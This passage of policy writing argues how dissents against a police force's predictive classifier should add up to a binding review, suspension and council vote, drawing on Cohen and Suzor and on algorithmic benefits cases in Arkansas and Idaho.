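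Cohen and Suzor's conditions include access to independent information. A counter-model's owner could supply some of it by publishing the number of dissents in each district, the reasons for them and the police's answers, without identifying anyone. Residents' groups could then use those records to challenge the policy, but they would need a formal way to do so, such as a right to put a question to the council and receive a written answer. They would also need money, since Cohen and Suzor observe that taking part is expensive and many public interest groups lack expertise. Without that support, the police and the vendor might be the only ones who read the data regularly.

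Finally, a check can correct individual cases while the policy behind them stays the same. *Push and Pushback* found that institutions often separate individual relief from policy change. Arkansas, for example, used an algorithm to cut disabled people's home care hours. It gave some plaintiffs relief but resisted an audit of the system. A police force could likewise drop every flag that its counter-model contested, report many corrections, and still rely on a classifier trained on biased arrests.

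Dissents should accumulate into a decision about the whole system. For example, an outside reviewer could examine 100 randomly chosen flags each quarter, including flags that nobody contested. If more than 25 lacked adequate support in each of two successive quarters, the force would have to stop using the classifier until the council voted to restart it. One bad quarter shouldn't be enough, because a sample of 100 can be off by about nine percentage points in either direction. The rule should also cover replacement products, since *Push and Pushback* notes that abandoned systems can reappear elsewhere.

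The force must also be unable to ignore the result. Idaho was still working on its replacement formula nine years after the ruling. A police contract could avoid such a delay by requiring the vendor to suspend the force's access once the reviewer reports a second bad quarter, with no payment due until the council votes.
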